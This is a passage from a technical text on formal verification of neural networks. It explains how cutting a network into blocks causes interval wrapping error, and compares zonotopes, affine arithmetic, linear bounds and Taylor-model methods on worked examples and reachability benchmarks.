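Cuts divide a network into blocks. In a block of linear layers, the verifier can multiply the matrices first and take absolute values only once, at the end. If the cuts lie after layers $k_1 < \dots < k_m$, the blocks have the matrices

$$B_1 = W_{k_1} \cdots W_1, \quad B_2 = W_{k_2} \cdots W_{k_1+1}, \quad \dots, \quad B_{m+1} = W_L \cdots W_{k_m+1},$$

and an input box with half-widths $r$ leads to an output box with half-widths

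$$|B_{m+1}| \cdots |B_2|\,|B_1|\, r.$$

Without cuts, there is a single block, and the formula gives the smallest output box, $|W_L \cdots W_1|\,r$. With a cut after every layer, it gives the IBP box.

Take twelve layers that all have the matrix $W$ from the two-step example of wrapping, with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the input box $[-1,1]^2$. Because $W^2 = 2I$, the true output set is $[-64,64]^2$. A block of even length $\ell$ has the matrix $2^{\ell/2} I$ and multiplies the half-width by $2^{\ell/2}$. A block of odd length has the matrix $2^{(\ell-1)/2}\, W$ and multiplies the half-width by $2^{(\ell+1)/2}$, which is $\sqrt 2$ times more than its length alone would suggest. If $q$ blocks have odd length, the output half-width is therefore

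$$64 \cdot 2^{q/2}.$$

| Cuts after layers | Number of cuts | Blocks of odd length | Output half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 128 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 | 0 | 64 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 3 | 4 | 256 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 4 | 256 |
| 1 to 11 | 11 | 12 | 4,096 |

Of the 165 ways to place three cuts among the eleven hidden layers, 10 keep the half-width exact, 120 double it and 35 quadruple it. Even five cuts keep it exact if they are well placed. The same results hold for a ReLU network whose biases are large enough to keep all the computed intervals positive, because ReLU then changes nothing.

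In other networks, such as those with the random orthogonal matrices that Krukowski and colleagues studied, only the number of cuts matters. The product of these matrices is again a random orthogonal matrix, so every block widens a cube by about the same factor, $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ for $n$ neurons, however many layers it contains. With $m$ cuts, the output box is about $(\sqrt{2n/\pi})^m$ times as wide as it would be without cuts. For 200 neurons, this factor is about 11 for one cut, 127 for two and 1,400 for three.

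There is no upper limit to the error one cut can introduce, as in the network that adds $x$ and $-x$, whose true output range has width zero.

### Why an extra cut cannot help optimal blocks

For linear layers, the reason is the triangle inequality. Suppose a new cut splits a block with matrix $QP$ into a first part $P$ and a second part $Q$. Each entry of the product satisfies

$$\Big|\sum_k Q_{ik} P_{kj}\Big| \le \sum_k |Q_{ik}|\,|P_{kj}|,$$

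so no entry of $|QP|$ exceeds the corresponding entry of $|Q|\,|P|$. All other factors in the blockwise formula are nonnegative, so replacing $|QP|$ by $|Q|\,|P|$ cannot reduce any half-width of the output.

The same holds with ReLU layers, provided the verifier finds the interval hull of each block's exact image. Let a box $I$ enter a block that computes $g \circ f$, and let the new cut lie between $f$ and $g$. The proof has three steps:

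1. The hull of $f(I)$ contains $f(I)$, so $g$ maps it onto a set that contains $g(f(I))$.
2. The hull of a larger set is at least as large, so $\operatorname{hull}(g(\operatorname{hull}(f(I))))$ contains $\operatorname{hull}(g(f(I)))$. The box that leaves the block has therefore grown or stayed the same.
3. Every later block receives a box that contains the earlier one, and by the same argument returns a box that contains its earlier result.

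The result applies to two divisions only if one contains all the cuts of the other. Cutting after layers 3, 6 and 9 and cutting after every second layer do not meet this condition, since each has cuts that the other lacks, so the division with fewer cuts can have the larger error.

The proof uses only two properties of the interval hull, that it contains the set and that it never shrinks when the set grows. Polytopes with fixed face directions have a smallest enclosure with the same properties, so the result applies to them too. For zonotopes, a smallest enclosure may not exist. The triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is the intersection of two zonotopes, the unit square and the parallelogram with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A smallest zonotope containing the triangle would have to lie inside both, so it would be the triangle itself, which is not a zonotope.

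### Composing best abstractions

Abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot founded in the 1970s, expresses the same result more generally. An analyser replaces sets of program states by simpler descriptions, such as boxes. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, define the best correct approximation of a function as the most precise sound rule that the chosen kind of description allows. For boxes, this rule is

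$$\hat f(B) = \operatorname{hull}(f(B)).$$

Composing the best rules for $f$ and $g$ gives a sound rule for $g \circ f$, but not necessarily the best one. The two agree on the box $B$ exactly when

$$\operatorname{hull}\big(g(\operatorname{hull}(f(B)))\big) = \operatorname{hull}\big(g(f(B))\big).$$

When the equation holds, Carpenter and Giacobazzi call $g$ locally complete on $f(B)$. The hull may still add extra points at the cut, but they do not widen the next box. If the equation holds for every set, not just $f(B)$, $g$ is complete.

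*Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* gives an example in which the description records only a number's sign. Squaring is complete, since the sign of a number determines the sign of its square. Addition is incomplete, since an analyser given only the signs of $-1$ and $1$ cannot determine that their sum is 0. According to *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009), one can always define a best correct approximation, but complete approximations are uncommon. That paper builds on a constructive characterisation of completeness that Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari published in 2000.

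In a network, local completeness can hold for one input region and fail for another. Let the hidden layer compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let the output be $h_1 + h_2$. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, the second neuron is always zero, and a box at the hidden layer gives the exact output range $[0,1]$. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the true range is still $[0,1]$, but the box gives $[0,2]$. For a block of linear layers, the condition depends only on the signs of sums over paths. Each neuron at the cut has one sum for each input and output of the block, which is the total contribution of all paths from that input to that output through the neuron. The cut adds no error, whatever the input box, exactly when no two neurons at the cut have sums of opposite sign for the same input and output. Mao and colleagues' condition for two layers is the case with one layer on each side of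 the cut.

Checking the condition can be as hard as the original problem. Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove that no algorithm can decide local completeness for all programs if the abstraction retains some information but cannot represent the given input set exactly. A feed-forward ReLU network is much simpler than a general program, and one can check the condition by computing both hulls exactly. But this requires analysing the two parts together, which the cut was meant to avoid. *The Best of Abstract Interpretations* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2025) presents a logic for proving that the step-by-step analysis of a given program from a given abstract input yields the best possible result.

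### When a cut tightens the result

Most verifiers do not enclose blocks optimally, so a cut can reduce the error. For the same hidden layer with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the minimal-area zonotope includes values down to $-0.5$, although ReLU never produces negative values. If the verifier cuts at the hidden layer, it discards this zonotope and continues with the box $[0,1]^2$, which it obtains by applying ReLU to the input intervals.

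| Interface set | Range of $h_1 - h_2$ | Range of $h_1 + h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ | $[0, 1]$ |
| Interval hull of the zonotope | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ | $[-1, 2]$ |
| Box from the interval rule | $[-1, 1]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| Intersection of zonotope and box | $[-1, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ |
| True values | $[-1, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ |

The box gives a tighter bound on the difference and a looser bound on the sum. The bound on the difference improves because the box uses the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative, which the zonotope does not preserve. The interval hull of the zonotope adds no such information, so its bounds on both outputs are at least as loose as the zonotope's. Intersecting the zonotope with the box keeps the tighter bound on each output, but the intersection is a polytope and takes more work to propagate.

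Some verifiers with imperfect rules for single layers nevertheless never benefit from a cut. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, consider methods that bound an output by solving

$$\min\ c^{\mathsf T} z_L \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_0 \in X,\quad (z_{i-1}, z_i) \in S_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, L,$$

where $S_i$ is a set that encloses the graph of layer $i$, such as the triangle relaxation. They call a verifier separable if the constraints for different layers share no auxiliary variables. At a cut after layer $k$, the verifier first bounds $z_k$ in several fixed directions, which gives a polytope $I$. It then solves a second problem that contains only the constraints for the later layers and $z_k \in I$. Any values $z_0, \dots, z_L$ that satisfy the full problem have $z_k$ in $I$, so the later values also satisfy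 the second problem. The second minimum is therefore no higher than the first, and the bound is no tighter.

Exact mixed-integer programming, linear programming with triangle relaxations, and backward linear bounds such as CROWN are separable. Chen and colleagues could not find a separable form for forward linear bounds, which carry linear functions of the input from layer to layer. In their counterexample, a network imitates one time step of an oscillator and the verifier bounds two steps. With forward linear bounds, taking a box between the steps gave a tighter result than bounding both steps together, but with backward linear bounds it gave a looser one.

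The proof assumes that the sets $S_i$ are the same with and without the cut. In practice, the relaxation of a ReLU neuron depends on the interval computed for its input, and a cut can widen this interval. With triangles this only strengthens the result, because the triangle for a narrower interval lies inside the triangle for a wider one. With backward linear bounds, a different interval can make the verifier choose a different slope for the lower bound, and the proof then does not cover the comparison.

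### Enclosing only every k-th iterate

If one matrix acts at every step, a good spacing of the cuts can stop the growth altogether. Revol considers the iteration $x_{n+1} = A x_n + b$ with $\rho(A) < 1$ and $\rho(|A|) > 1$, for which the true sets stay bounded but boxing after every step makes the widths diverge. Combining $k$ steps gives

$$x_{n+k} = A^k x_n + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} A^i b.$$

Because $A^k$ tends to zero, $|A^k|$ does too, so the spectral radius $\rho(|A^k|)$ is below 1 for some $k$. The method encloses only every $k$-th iterate in a box for such a $k$, and the widths converge.

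For Revol's digital filter, the smallest suitable $k$ is 10, where $\rho(|A^{10}|)$ is about 0.78. If the inputs at different steps are treated as independent, the computed width of every tenth output settles near 1.2. The true range stays narrower than 0.6, so the computed range is about twice as wide as necessary. Computing the nine outputs in between from the preceding box gives widths of up to about 4.9.

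Lengthening the block can make the widths diverge again. With $k = 11$ the spectral radius is 1.51, and the widths diverge for every $k$ from 11 to 18. The next value for which they do not diverge is $k = 19$. As with the twelve layers, the result depends on how well the image of the box lines up with the coordinate axes at the cut.

In Revol's experiments with larger matrices, this was the tightest and fastest method. For $100 \times 100$ matrices it took 0.005 to 0.007 seconds, compared with 0.014 to 0.016 seconds for boxing after every step, and the search for $k$ added negligible time. All the other methods eventually diverged at this size. Revol nevertheless calls this method ad hoc and impossible to generalise. It requires the same affine map at every step. A verifier can multiply a network's matrices before boxing only if the ReLUs between them are stable. Otherwise it has to analyse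 a longer nonlinear block, which usually takes more time than analysing several short ones.

### Control loops

A control loop applies the same network controller at every time step. The network takes in the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a car, and outputs an action, which leads to the next state. Together, $T$ steps form one long computation that can be cut at any time step. Chen and colleagues call an analysis recursive if it encloses the state after every step and continues from that enclosure. A one-shot analysis computes the set for each time directly from the initial set.

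Chen and colleagues compared the one-shot and recursive methods on a cart that balances a pole. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons imitated the whole controlled system, and the verifier used linear programming with triangles. The recursive boxes quickly became too large to be useful, so only 8 steps of them were plotted. The one-shot boxes remained informative for 30 steps. The first 8 steps took 161.3 seconds in one shot and 3.1 seconds recursively, a factor of 52. Chen and colleagues plotted the sizes of the sets but gave no ratio between them.

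The difference in time was much smaller with backward linear bounds. On a version of the cart and pole with separate networks for the controller and part of the dynamics, 3 steps took 2.22 seconds in one shot and 1.01 seconds recursively. A factor of about 2 is expected, since computing each set from the start requires passing through $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ copies of the system instead of 3. For 8 steps the same count gives 36 copies instead of 8, a factor of only 4.5, so most of the factor of 52 must come from linear programs becoming harder to solve as they grow. The one-shot boxes were again tighter, but after 3 steps the boxes from both methods became too loose to be useful.

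Between these two extremes, a verifier can analyse several steps at a time. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, do this with mixed-integer programs and choose the cuts by hand. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, automate the choice for a given time budget. Their program works in two phases:

1. It computes the sets for times 1, 2, 3 and so on directly from the initial set. Before each longer computation, it estimates whether the remaining budget is sufficient for the whole task.
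2. When the budget no longer allows a longer computation, the program covers the remaining steps in jumps of roughly equal length, each starting from the last set of the previous jump.

For example, if the first phase reaches time 6 out of 20, the remaining 14 steps need three jumps. The program uses lengths of 5, 5 and 4 instead of 6, 6 and 2, because a short final jump could leave the last set loose. The first phase also keeps the early sets tight, so later jumps start from a small error.

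Sidrane and Tumova measured the error as the total size of the computed boxes over all time steps, divided by the total size of boxes drawn around one million simulated states. The table gives their results for a model car with two controllers, each with one hidden layer. The radius of a box is the sum of its half-widths.

| Controller | Cuts | Volume ratio | Radius ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
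| 100 neurons | after every step | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10.3 s |
| 100 neurons | chosen by hand | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 s |
| 100 neurons | chosen automatically | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 s |
| 200 neurons | after every step | 37.9 | 1.85 | 11.1 s |
| 200 neurons | chosen by hand | 5.29 | 1.30 | 378 s |
| 200 neurons | chosen automatically | 4.43 | 1.29 | 131 s |

For the smaller controller, the automatic method took 11 times as long as boxing after every step and reduced the total volume by a factor of about 10. The radius fell from 88% too large to 28% too large. The improvement looks much greater in volume because volume multiplies the errors of all the state variables.

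The automatic cuts were also better than the manual ones and took about a third of the time. On a pendulum and another standard test system, the automatic method was 21% and 24% faster, respectively, for a similar error. However, a larger budget does not guarantee a smaller error, because it moves the cuts instead of only removing some of them, so the divisions under the two budgets need not be comparable. Sidrane and Tumova also note that a short jump can give a tighter set than a long one if it starts from a tighter set. Likewise, in the twelve-layer example, a cut after layer 10 leaves a block of only two layers and does not enlarge the output box, while a cut after layer 3 leaves a block of nine layers and doubles the box.

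Avoiding all cuts is possible over long horizons if the controller is small enough. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) used backward linear bounds to compute 100 time steps in one shot for controllers with two hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons each. For a simple wheeled robot, the computation took 52 seconds with a learned model of its motion and 101 seconds with the exact equations. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, it took 2,153 seconds with the initial set split into four parts. The approximations inside the layers still accumulate without cuts. For a planner network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without bound even though the trajectories stayed bounded.

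Using a better-fitting set at each cut can also reduce the error, without removing any cuts. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between recursive and one-shot analysis of the oscillator narrowed when they used polytopes with 8 faces instead of boxes with 4. In the twelve-layer example, adding bounds on $y_1 + y_2$ and $y_1 - y_2$ to the box removes the loss. These bounds exactly describe the diamond that appears after an odd number of layers, so even a cut after every layer gives the true half-width of 64. In higher dimensions it is harder to know which directions to add, so Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) adapt them to the system in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*.

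### Choosing a cut

The measurements for control loops compare cuts between identical copies of a system. The layers of a feed-forward network differ in width and weights, so the measured ratios do not apply to them. The blockwise formula, however, is a simple way to compare possible cuts before running a verifier.

Suppose the user wants to bound one quantity $c^{\mathsf T} z_L$, such as the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. Choose a typical input and treat each ReLU as on or off, as it is at that input, so that layer $i$ becomes a matrix $M_i$. For a cut after layer $k$, let

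$$a = c^{\mathsf T} M_L \cdots M_{k+1}, \qquad h = |M_k \cdots M_1|\, r.$$

The number $a_j$ measures how strongly the final quantity responds to neuron $j$ at the cut, and $h_j$ is the half-width of that neuron's interval. The half-width of the final quantity with this one cut is

$$\sum_j |a_j|\, h_j,$$

compared with $|c^{\mathsf T} M_L \cdots M_1|\, r$ without a cut. The cut with the smallest sum loses the least. Computing $h$ for every layer takes about 31 million multiplications per layer in a network with 784 inputs and 200 neurons per layer, which is about as much as applying one affine layer to a zonotope.

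Neither factor is sufficient by itself. Multiplying all the weights and biases of a layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 makes the interface box ten times as wide, but does not change the network's output or the sum. The later part of the network also matters. For example, if the hidden layer is $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ with inputs in $[-1,1]$, the output $z_1 + z_2$ has a true half-width of 2, and the cut gives 4. The output $z_1 + 0.1 z_2$ also has a true half-width of 2, but the cut gives only 2.2. The interface box is the same in both cases, but the second output hardly depends on the correlation that the box discards.

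Narrow layers are often good places for a cut. At a layer with a single neuron, the interval hull equals the reachable set, so a cut loses nothing, whatever comes before or after. Mao and colleagues analysed a linear network that compresses its data to $k$ numbers and reconstructs the data from them. A cut at the compressed layer widens the output box by a factor of about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$, or about 8 for $k = 100$. Width is only a rough guide, however, because the loss depends on how much the contributions cancel across the cut. If a layer's two neurons contain $x$ and $-x$ and the next layer adds them, the exact sum is zero, but a cut between the layers turns it into an interval. A cut at a very wide layer loses nothing if all the weights in the network are nonnegative, because no contributions cancel.

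There is no general reason to prefer early or late cuts. The error from an early cut passes through more layers, but the set at a late cut may already have grown, so boxing it can add more error. In the twelve-layer example the two effects balance exactly, and a cut after layer 1 leads to the same final error as a cut after layer 11.

The sum is only an estimate when some neurons are unstable, because it assumes that each ReLU stays on or off. A wider interface box can also make more neurons in the later part unstable, and the verifier then has to relax them. One can detect this by running IBP from the interface box through the later part for each of the best few candidate cuts and counting the unstable neurons. Among cuts with similar sums, the one with the fewest unstable neurons is probably the safest choice.

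## Keeping dependencies symbolic across a cut

A box at a cut discards every relation between the neurons, so even a well-placed cut can lose precision. A verifier can reduce this loss with a symbolic interface, which passes on each neuron's value as an expression in shared variables, such as the noise symbols of a zonotope, instead of a range. Terms with the same variable can then still cancel in later layers.

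### Two kinds of lost correlation

A cut can destroy correlations among the neurons at the cut, and it can destroy correlations between those neurons and the network's input. The hidden layer with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ shows both. With $x = \varepsilon_1$ in $[-1,1]$, its minimal-area zonotope is

$$h_1 = 0.25 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.25 - 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_3.$$

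A box widens the range of $h_1 + h_2$ to $[0,2]$, whereas the zonotope gives the exact range $[0,1]$ because $\varepsilon_1$ cancels. This cancellation depends only on the relation between $h_1$ and $h_2$, so renaming $\varepsilon_1$ in both expressions would not change the result.

A skip connection carries a value past one or more layers and combines it with a later result. Suppose that one brings $x$ to the output, which computes $h_1 - h_2 - x$. This is always 0. The zonotope gives

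$$\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_2 - 0.25\varepsilon_3 - \varepsilon_1 = 0.25\varepsilon_2 - 0.25\varepsilon_3,$$

with range $[-0.5, 0.5]$. If the verifier renames the symbols at the cut, $\varepsilon_1$ no longer cancels and the range becomes $[-2.5, 2.5]$. A box does slightly better, with $[-2,2]$, because it excludes negative values of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

Adding constraints to the zonotope does not remove the remaining error. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) adds the two constraints that turn each ReLU's parallelogram into a triangle. These constraints make the range of $h_1 - h_2$ exact, but the triangles still allow $x = 0$, $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the bound on $h_1 - h_2 - x$ stays at $[-0.5,0.5]$.

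In a network without skip connections, the layers after the cut depend only on the values at the cut, so renaming a zonotope's symbols there loses nothing if the user only wants to bound the output. Renaming does remove the link to the input, which matters when the property relates the output to the input, or when the network controls a system whose next state depends on both the current state and the network's action.

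Suppose a controller computes $u = -(h_1 - h_2)$, which equals $-x$, and the system moves from $x$ to $x + u/2$. The true state halves at every step. A verifier that passes on only the range $[-1,1]$ of $u$ computes $[-1.5, 1.5]$ for the next state, and after ten steps its interval is 58 times as wide as the first. With the noise symbol of $x$, the next state is

$$0.5\varepsilon_1 - 0.125\varepsilon_2 + 0.125\varepsilon_3,$$

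with range $[-0.75, 0.75]$. These bounds shrink by a quarter at every step, which is enough to prove that the state converges to 0.

### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, define addition and subtraction symbol by symbol. Krukowski and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the expressions $1 + x + 2y$ and $1 - x - 2y + z$, where each variable ranges over $[-1,1]$. Interval arithmetic bounds their sum by $[-5,9]$. Affine arithmetic cancels $x$ and $y$, which leaves $2 + z$ and gives the exact range $[1,3]$.

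A zonotope is a list of such quantities with common noise symbols. To preserve the link to the input across a cut, the verifier also has to keep track of which symbol is which:

1. At the cut, it stores the centre, the generators and a label for each generator's noise symbol.
2. An affine layer multiplies the centre and the generators by the weight matrix and leaves the labels unchanged.
3. An unstable ReLU scales the neuron's entries and adds a generator with a new label.
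4. At a skip connection, the verifier matches the generators of the two layers by label, fills in zeros where a label is missing, and adds the entries.

Without the labels, step 4 would treat the two layers as independent.

Affine arithmetic can give wider bounds than interval arithmetic for nonlinear operations. Rump and Kashiwagi give the example of squaring $2 + \varepsilon$, which ranges over $[1,3]$. The usual product rule gives $4 + 4\varepsilon + \varepsilon'$, with range $[-1,9]$, while interval arithmetic gives the exact range $[1,9]$. A program that then computes the reciprocal of the affine result stops with a division by zero. To avoid this, they keep an ordinary interval alongside each affine quantity, as PyRAT does.

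Retaining correlations does not stop the error from growing, as the water-tank experiments by Fingerhut and colleagues show.

### Doubletons

Each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol, so affine expressions become longer from layer to layer. Doubletons avoid this by keeping the accumulated errors in a single box with adjustable directions. They come from validated solvers for differential equations, and Krukowski and colleagues adapted them to neural networks. A doubleton has the form

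$$X = \{\, x + Cr + Qq \;:\; r \in \mathbf r,\ q \in \mathbf q \,\},$$

where $\mathbf r$ and $\mathbf q$ are boxes. The term $Cr$ describes how the layer depends linearly on the input, and $Qq$ contains the errors so far. An affine layer multiplies $x$, $C$ and $Q$ by the weights and adds no error.

At a ReLU layer, the verifier replaces the function with a linear map $L$ plus an error that lies in a small box $\Delta$. It then has to combine the old errors $LQq$ with the new ones. To do so, it chooses new directions $\tilde Q$ and a matrix $A$ with $\tilde Q A = I$, and computes the new error box as

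$$\tilde{\mathbf q} = (ALQ)\,\mathbf q + A\Delta.$$

The verifier has to multiply the matrices $A$, $L$ and $Q$ before applying them to the box, because applying them one at a time would bring back the wrapping. One choice of $\tilde Q$ comes from a QR factorisation of $LQ$, as in Lohner's method. The dependence on the input through $C$ therefore involves no wrapping, but the verifier encloses the accumulated errors in a new box at every ReLU layer.

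Krukowski and colleagues compared IBP, affine arithmetic and doubletons on classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They took points near the boundary between two classes, drew a box around each point and computed the range of the class probabilities. For reference, they drew the smallest box containing the outputs for 1,000 random points from the input box.

Affine arithmetic and doubletons gave almost identical ranges, both much narrower than those from IBP. At perturbations where affine arithmetic still gave useful bounds, IBP often returned a width of 1, meaning a probability could be anything from 0 to 1. On the medium and large MNIST networks, the affine bounds were close to the sampled range. The sampled range is never wider than the true range, so the bounds are at least as close to the true range. Krukowski and colleagues present the results mainly in logarithmic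 plots, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. The gap between IBP and the other methods was smaller for networks trained with IBP.

These networks have no skip connections, and the experiment measured only outputs, so the improvement comes from correlations among hidden neurons. The two symbolic methods also gave similar results, which suggests that re-boxing the errors in suitable directions lost little precision in these networks. But the computing time for doubletons grows with the cube of the widest layer's width. It was already unacceptably long for the smallest convolutional network on colour images, and Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic instead.

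### Substituting back to the input

Other verifiers store linear inequalities instead of noise symbols. ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, keeps a lower and an upper linear function of the input for each neuron. This works well for stable neurons, but for an unstable neuron ReluVal replaces the lower function with 0, and the upper function with a constant if that function can be negative. For $h_1$ and $h_2$ this gives $[0,1]$ each, so the interface is the ordinary box and the correlations are lost.

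DeepPoly and CROWN retain sloping bounds for unstable neurons. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$ they use

$$\alpha x \le h_1 \le \tfrac{x+1}{2}, \qquad -\alpha x \le h_2 \le \tfrac{1-x}{2},$$

with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, here the same for both neurons. To find an upper bound on a later quantity, the verifier works backwards:

1. It writes the quantity as a linear function of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
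2. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower bound.
3. It substitutes the affine layer and collects terms, which gives a linear function of the preceding layer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only input variables remain, then finds the maximum over the input box.

For $h_1 + h_2$, the upper bounds add up to exactly 1. For $h_1 - h_2 - x$, the substitution gives

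$$\tfrac{x+1}{2} + \alpha x - x = \tfrac12 + \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x.$$

DeepPoly uses a slope of 0 or 1, and either one gives a maximum of 1. A slope of $1/2$ gives a maximum of $0.5$, the same as the zonotope. α-CROWN can find this slope by optimisation.

Back-substitution still needs boxes, since the bounds for each ReLU depend on the interval of its input. Suppose the next layer contains the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1.2)$, whose output is always 0. IBP computes the input interval $[-1.2, 0.8]$ and the output bound 0.8. If the verifier uses this interval to choose the upper line and then substitutes back, it obtains

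$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1.2) \le 0.4\,(h_1 + h_2) \le 0.4.$$

If the verifier also computes the input interval by back-substitution, it gets $[-1.2, -0.2]$, which means the neuron is always off, and so it obtains exactly 0. A box used in this way is less harmful than a box at a cut, because the verifier can still substitute back to earlier layers. Computing every interval by back-substitution takes more time, since each layer requires its own pass back to the input.

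A cut interrupts this process. Suppose the first layer computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the second copies it into $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the output is $y_1 - y_2$. If the verifier cuts at the second layer and keeps only the linear bounds $x/2 \le y_i \le (x+1)/2$, the upper bound on the output is $1/2$. Without the cut, the coefficients of $h$ cancel and the result is 0. A zonotope at the cut also gives 0, because both copies contain the same noise symbol for the ReLU error. Linear bounds in the input can therefore preserve each neuron's dependence on the input but lose a correlation between neurons.

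### Taylor models and symbolic remainders

A Taylor model, which encloses each neuron's value in a polynomial $p(x)$ plus a remainder interval $I$, has the same weakness. For the two copies of $h$, the polynomials cancel but the remainders do not, because interval arithmetic treats them as independent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express* that Taylor models therefore suffer from wrapping even though the polynomial part records how each neuron depends on the input.

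Their tool uses symbolic remainders, which Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, adapted from solvers for differential equations. Let $Q_i$ contain the linear coefficients of the polynomials that approximate the activation functions in layer $i$. The ordinary method multiplies the old remainder by $Q_i W_i$ and boxes the result at every layer. With symbolic remainders, the verifier stores the intervals and the matrices separately. If $I_1$ is the error in the input and $J_i$ the new error from layer $i$, the remainder after layer $i$ is

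$$J_i + Q_iW_i\,J_{i-1} + \dots + Q_iW_i\cdots Q_2W_2\,J_1 + Q_iW_i\cdots Q_1W_1\,I_1.$$

The verifier multiplies the matrices in each term first and applies the product to the interval only when it needs a range. In the two-step example of wrapping, this removes all of the excess. The method covers only the linear part of each polynomial, so the verifier still evaluates the remainder from the other terms as an interval and adds it to $J_i$.

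ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, so POLAR-Express approximates it with a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted average of the function's values at equally spaced points. On an interval around zero, this polynomial $p$ never lies below ReLU, and the gap is largest at 0, so shifting $p$ down by $p(0)/2$ and adding the remainder $[-p(0)/2,\ p(0)/2]$ encloses the function. On $[-1,1]$, the polynomial of order 1 is $(x+1)/2$, which gives the same parallelogram as the zonotope rule. The polynomial of order 2 is $(x+1)^2/4$, which halves the remainder from $\pm 0.25$ to $\pm 0.125$. With order 2, the polynomial terms in $h_1 - h_2 - x$ cancel, which leaves $[-0.25, 0.25]$.

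| Interface | Range of $h_1 + h_2$ | Range of $h_1 - h_2 - x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Box | $[0, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| Zonotope with renamed symbols | $[0, 1]$ | $[-2.5, 2.5]$ |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 | $[0, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| Linear bounds, slope $1/2$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[-0.5, 0.5]$ |
| Zonotope with original symbols | $[0, 1]$ | $[-0.5, 0.5]$ |
| Polynomials of order 2 | $[0, 1]$ | $[-0.25, 0.25]$ |
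| True values | $[0, 1]$ | $0$ |

The last range shrinks slowly as the order increases. Order 4 reduces it to $\pm 0.19$, and reaching $\pm 0.04$ requires an order of about 100.

### Tests with and without symbolic remainders

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of symbolic remainders on a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons each. The verifier computed 50 control steps, and the table gives the width of the remainder for one state variable at the last step. These runs used only Taylor polynomials, without Bernstein polynomials.

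| Radius of initial set | Order | Width without ($10^{-4}$) | Width with ($10^{-4}$) | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 229 s | 233 s |
| 0.05 | 4 | 4.9 | 0.62 | 332 s | 270 s |
| 0.1 | 2 | failed | 23 | – | 319 s |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 | 1.9 | 431 s | 304 s |
| 0.2 | 4 | 50 | 9.2 | 761 s | 403 s |

In the seven settings where both versions finished, including those with order 3, symbolic remainders made the result between 4.7 and 8.4 times narrower. They also saved time in six of the seven, which Huang and colleagues explain by noting that tighter sets leave less work for the rest of the analysis. The verifier does have to update all the earlier matrix products at each layer, and the time for this grows with the square of the number of layers, but the controller has few layers. For the largest initial set, with radius 0.4, only the combination of symbolic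 remainders, Bernstein polynomials and order 4 completed all 50 steps.

The comparison changes only one component, so it is good evidence that wrapping in the remainders was a major source of error. However, it covers only one system, and the remainder is only part of the computed set. The improvement could also differ for ReLU networks, because a ReLU's approximation error shrinks more slowly than a sigmoid's as the input interval narrows.

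Wang and colleagues compared whole tools to examine the link between a controller's input and output. One combination used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's action and passed the resulting interval to Flow\*, which computes the system's motion. Passing only an interval discards the relation between the state and the action, as in the example with $u = -x$. The combination reached a conclusion for 2 of 29 pairs of system and controller, while POLAR-Express reached one for all 29. On a cruise-control system, POLAR-Express took less than 5 seconds on a single thread, while the combination was still inconclusive after 1,806 seconds.

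The tools differ in many other ways, and POLAR-Express's own developers ran the tests, but the difference is so large that implementation details alone are unlikely to explain it. α,β-CROWN computes tight output ranges, but a tight range for the action does not help much if the verifier then combines every action in it with every state.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes extend noise symbols to powers and products. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, define them as all points

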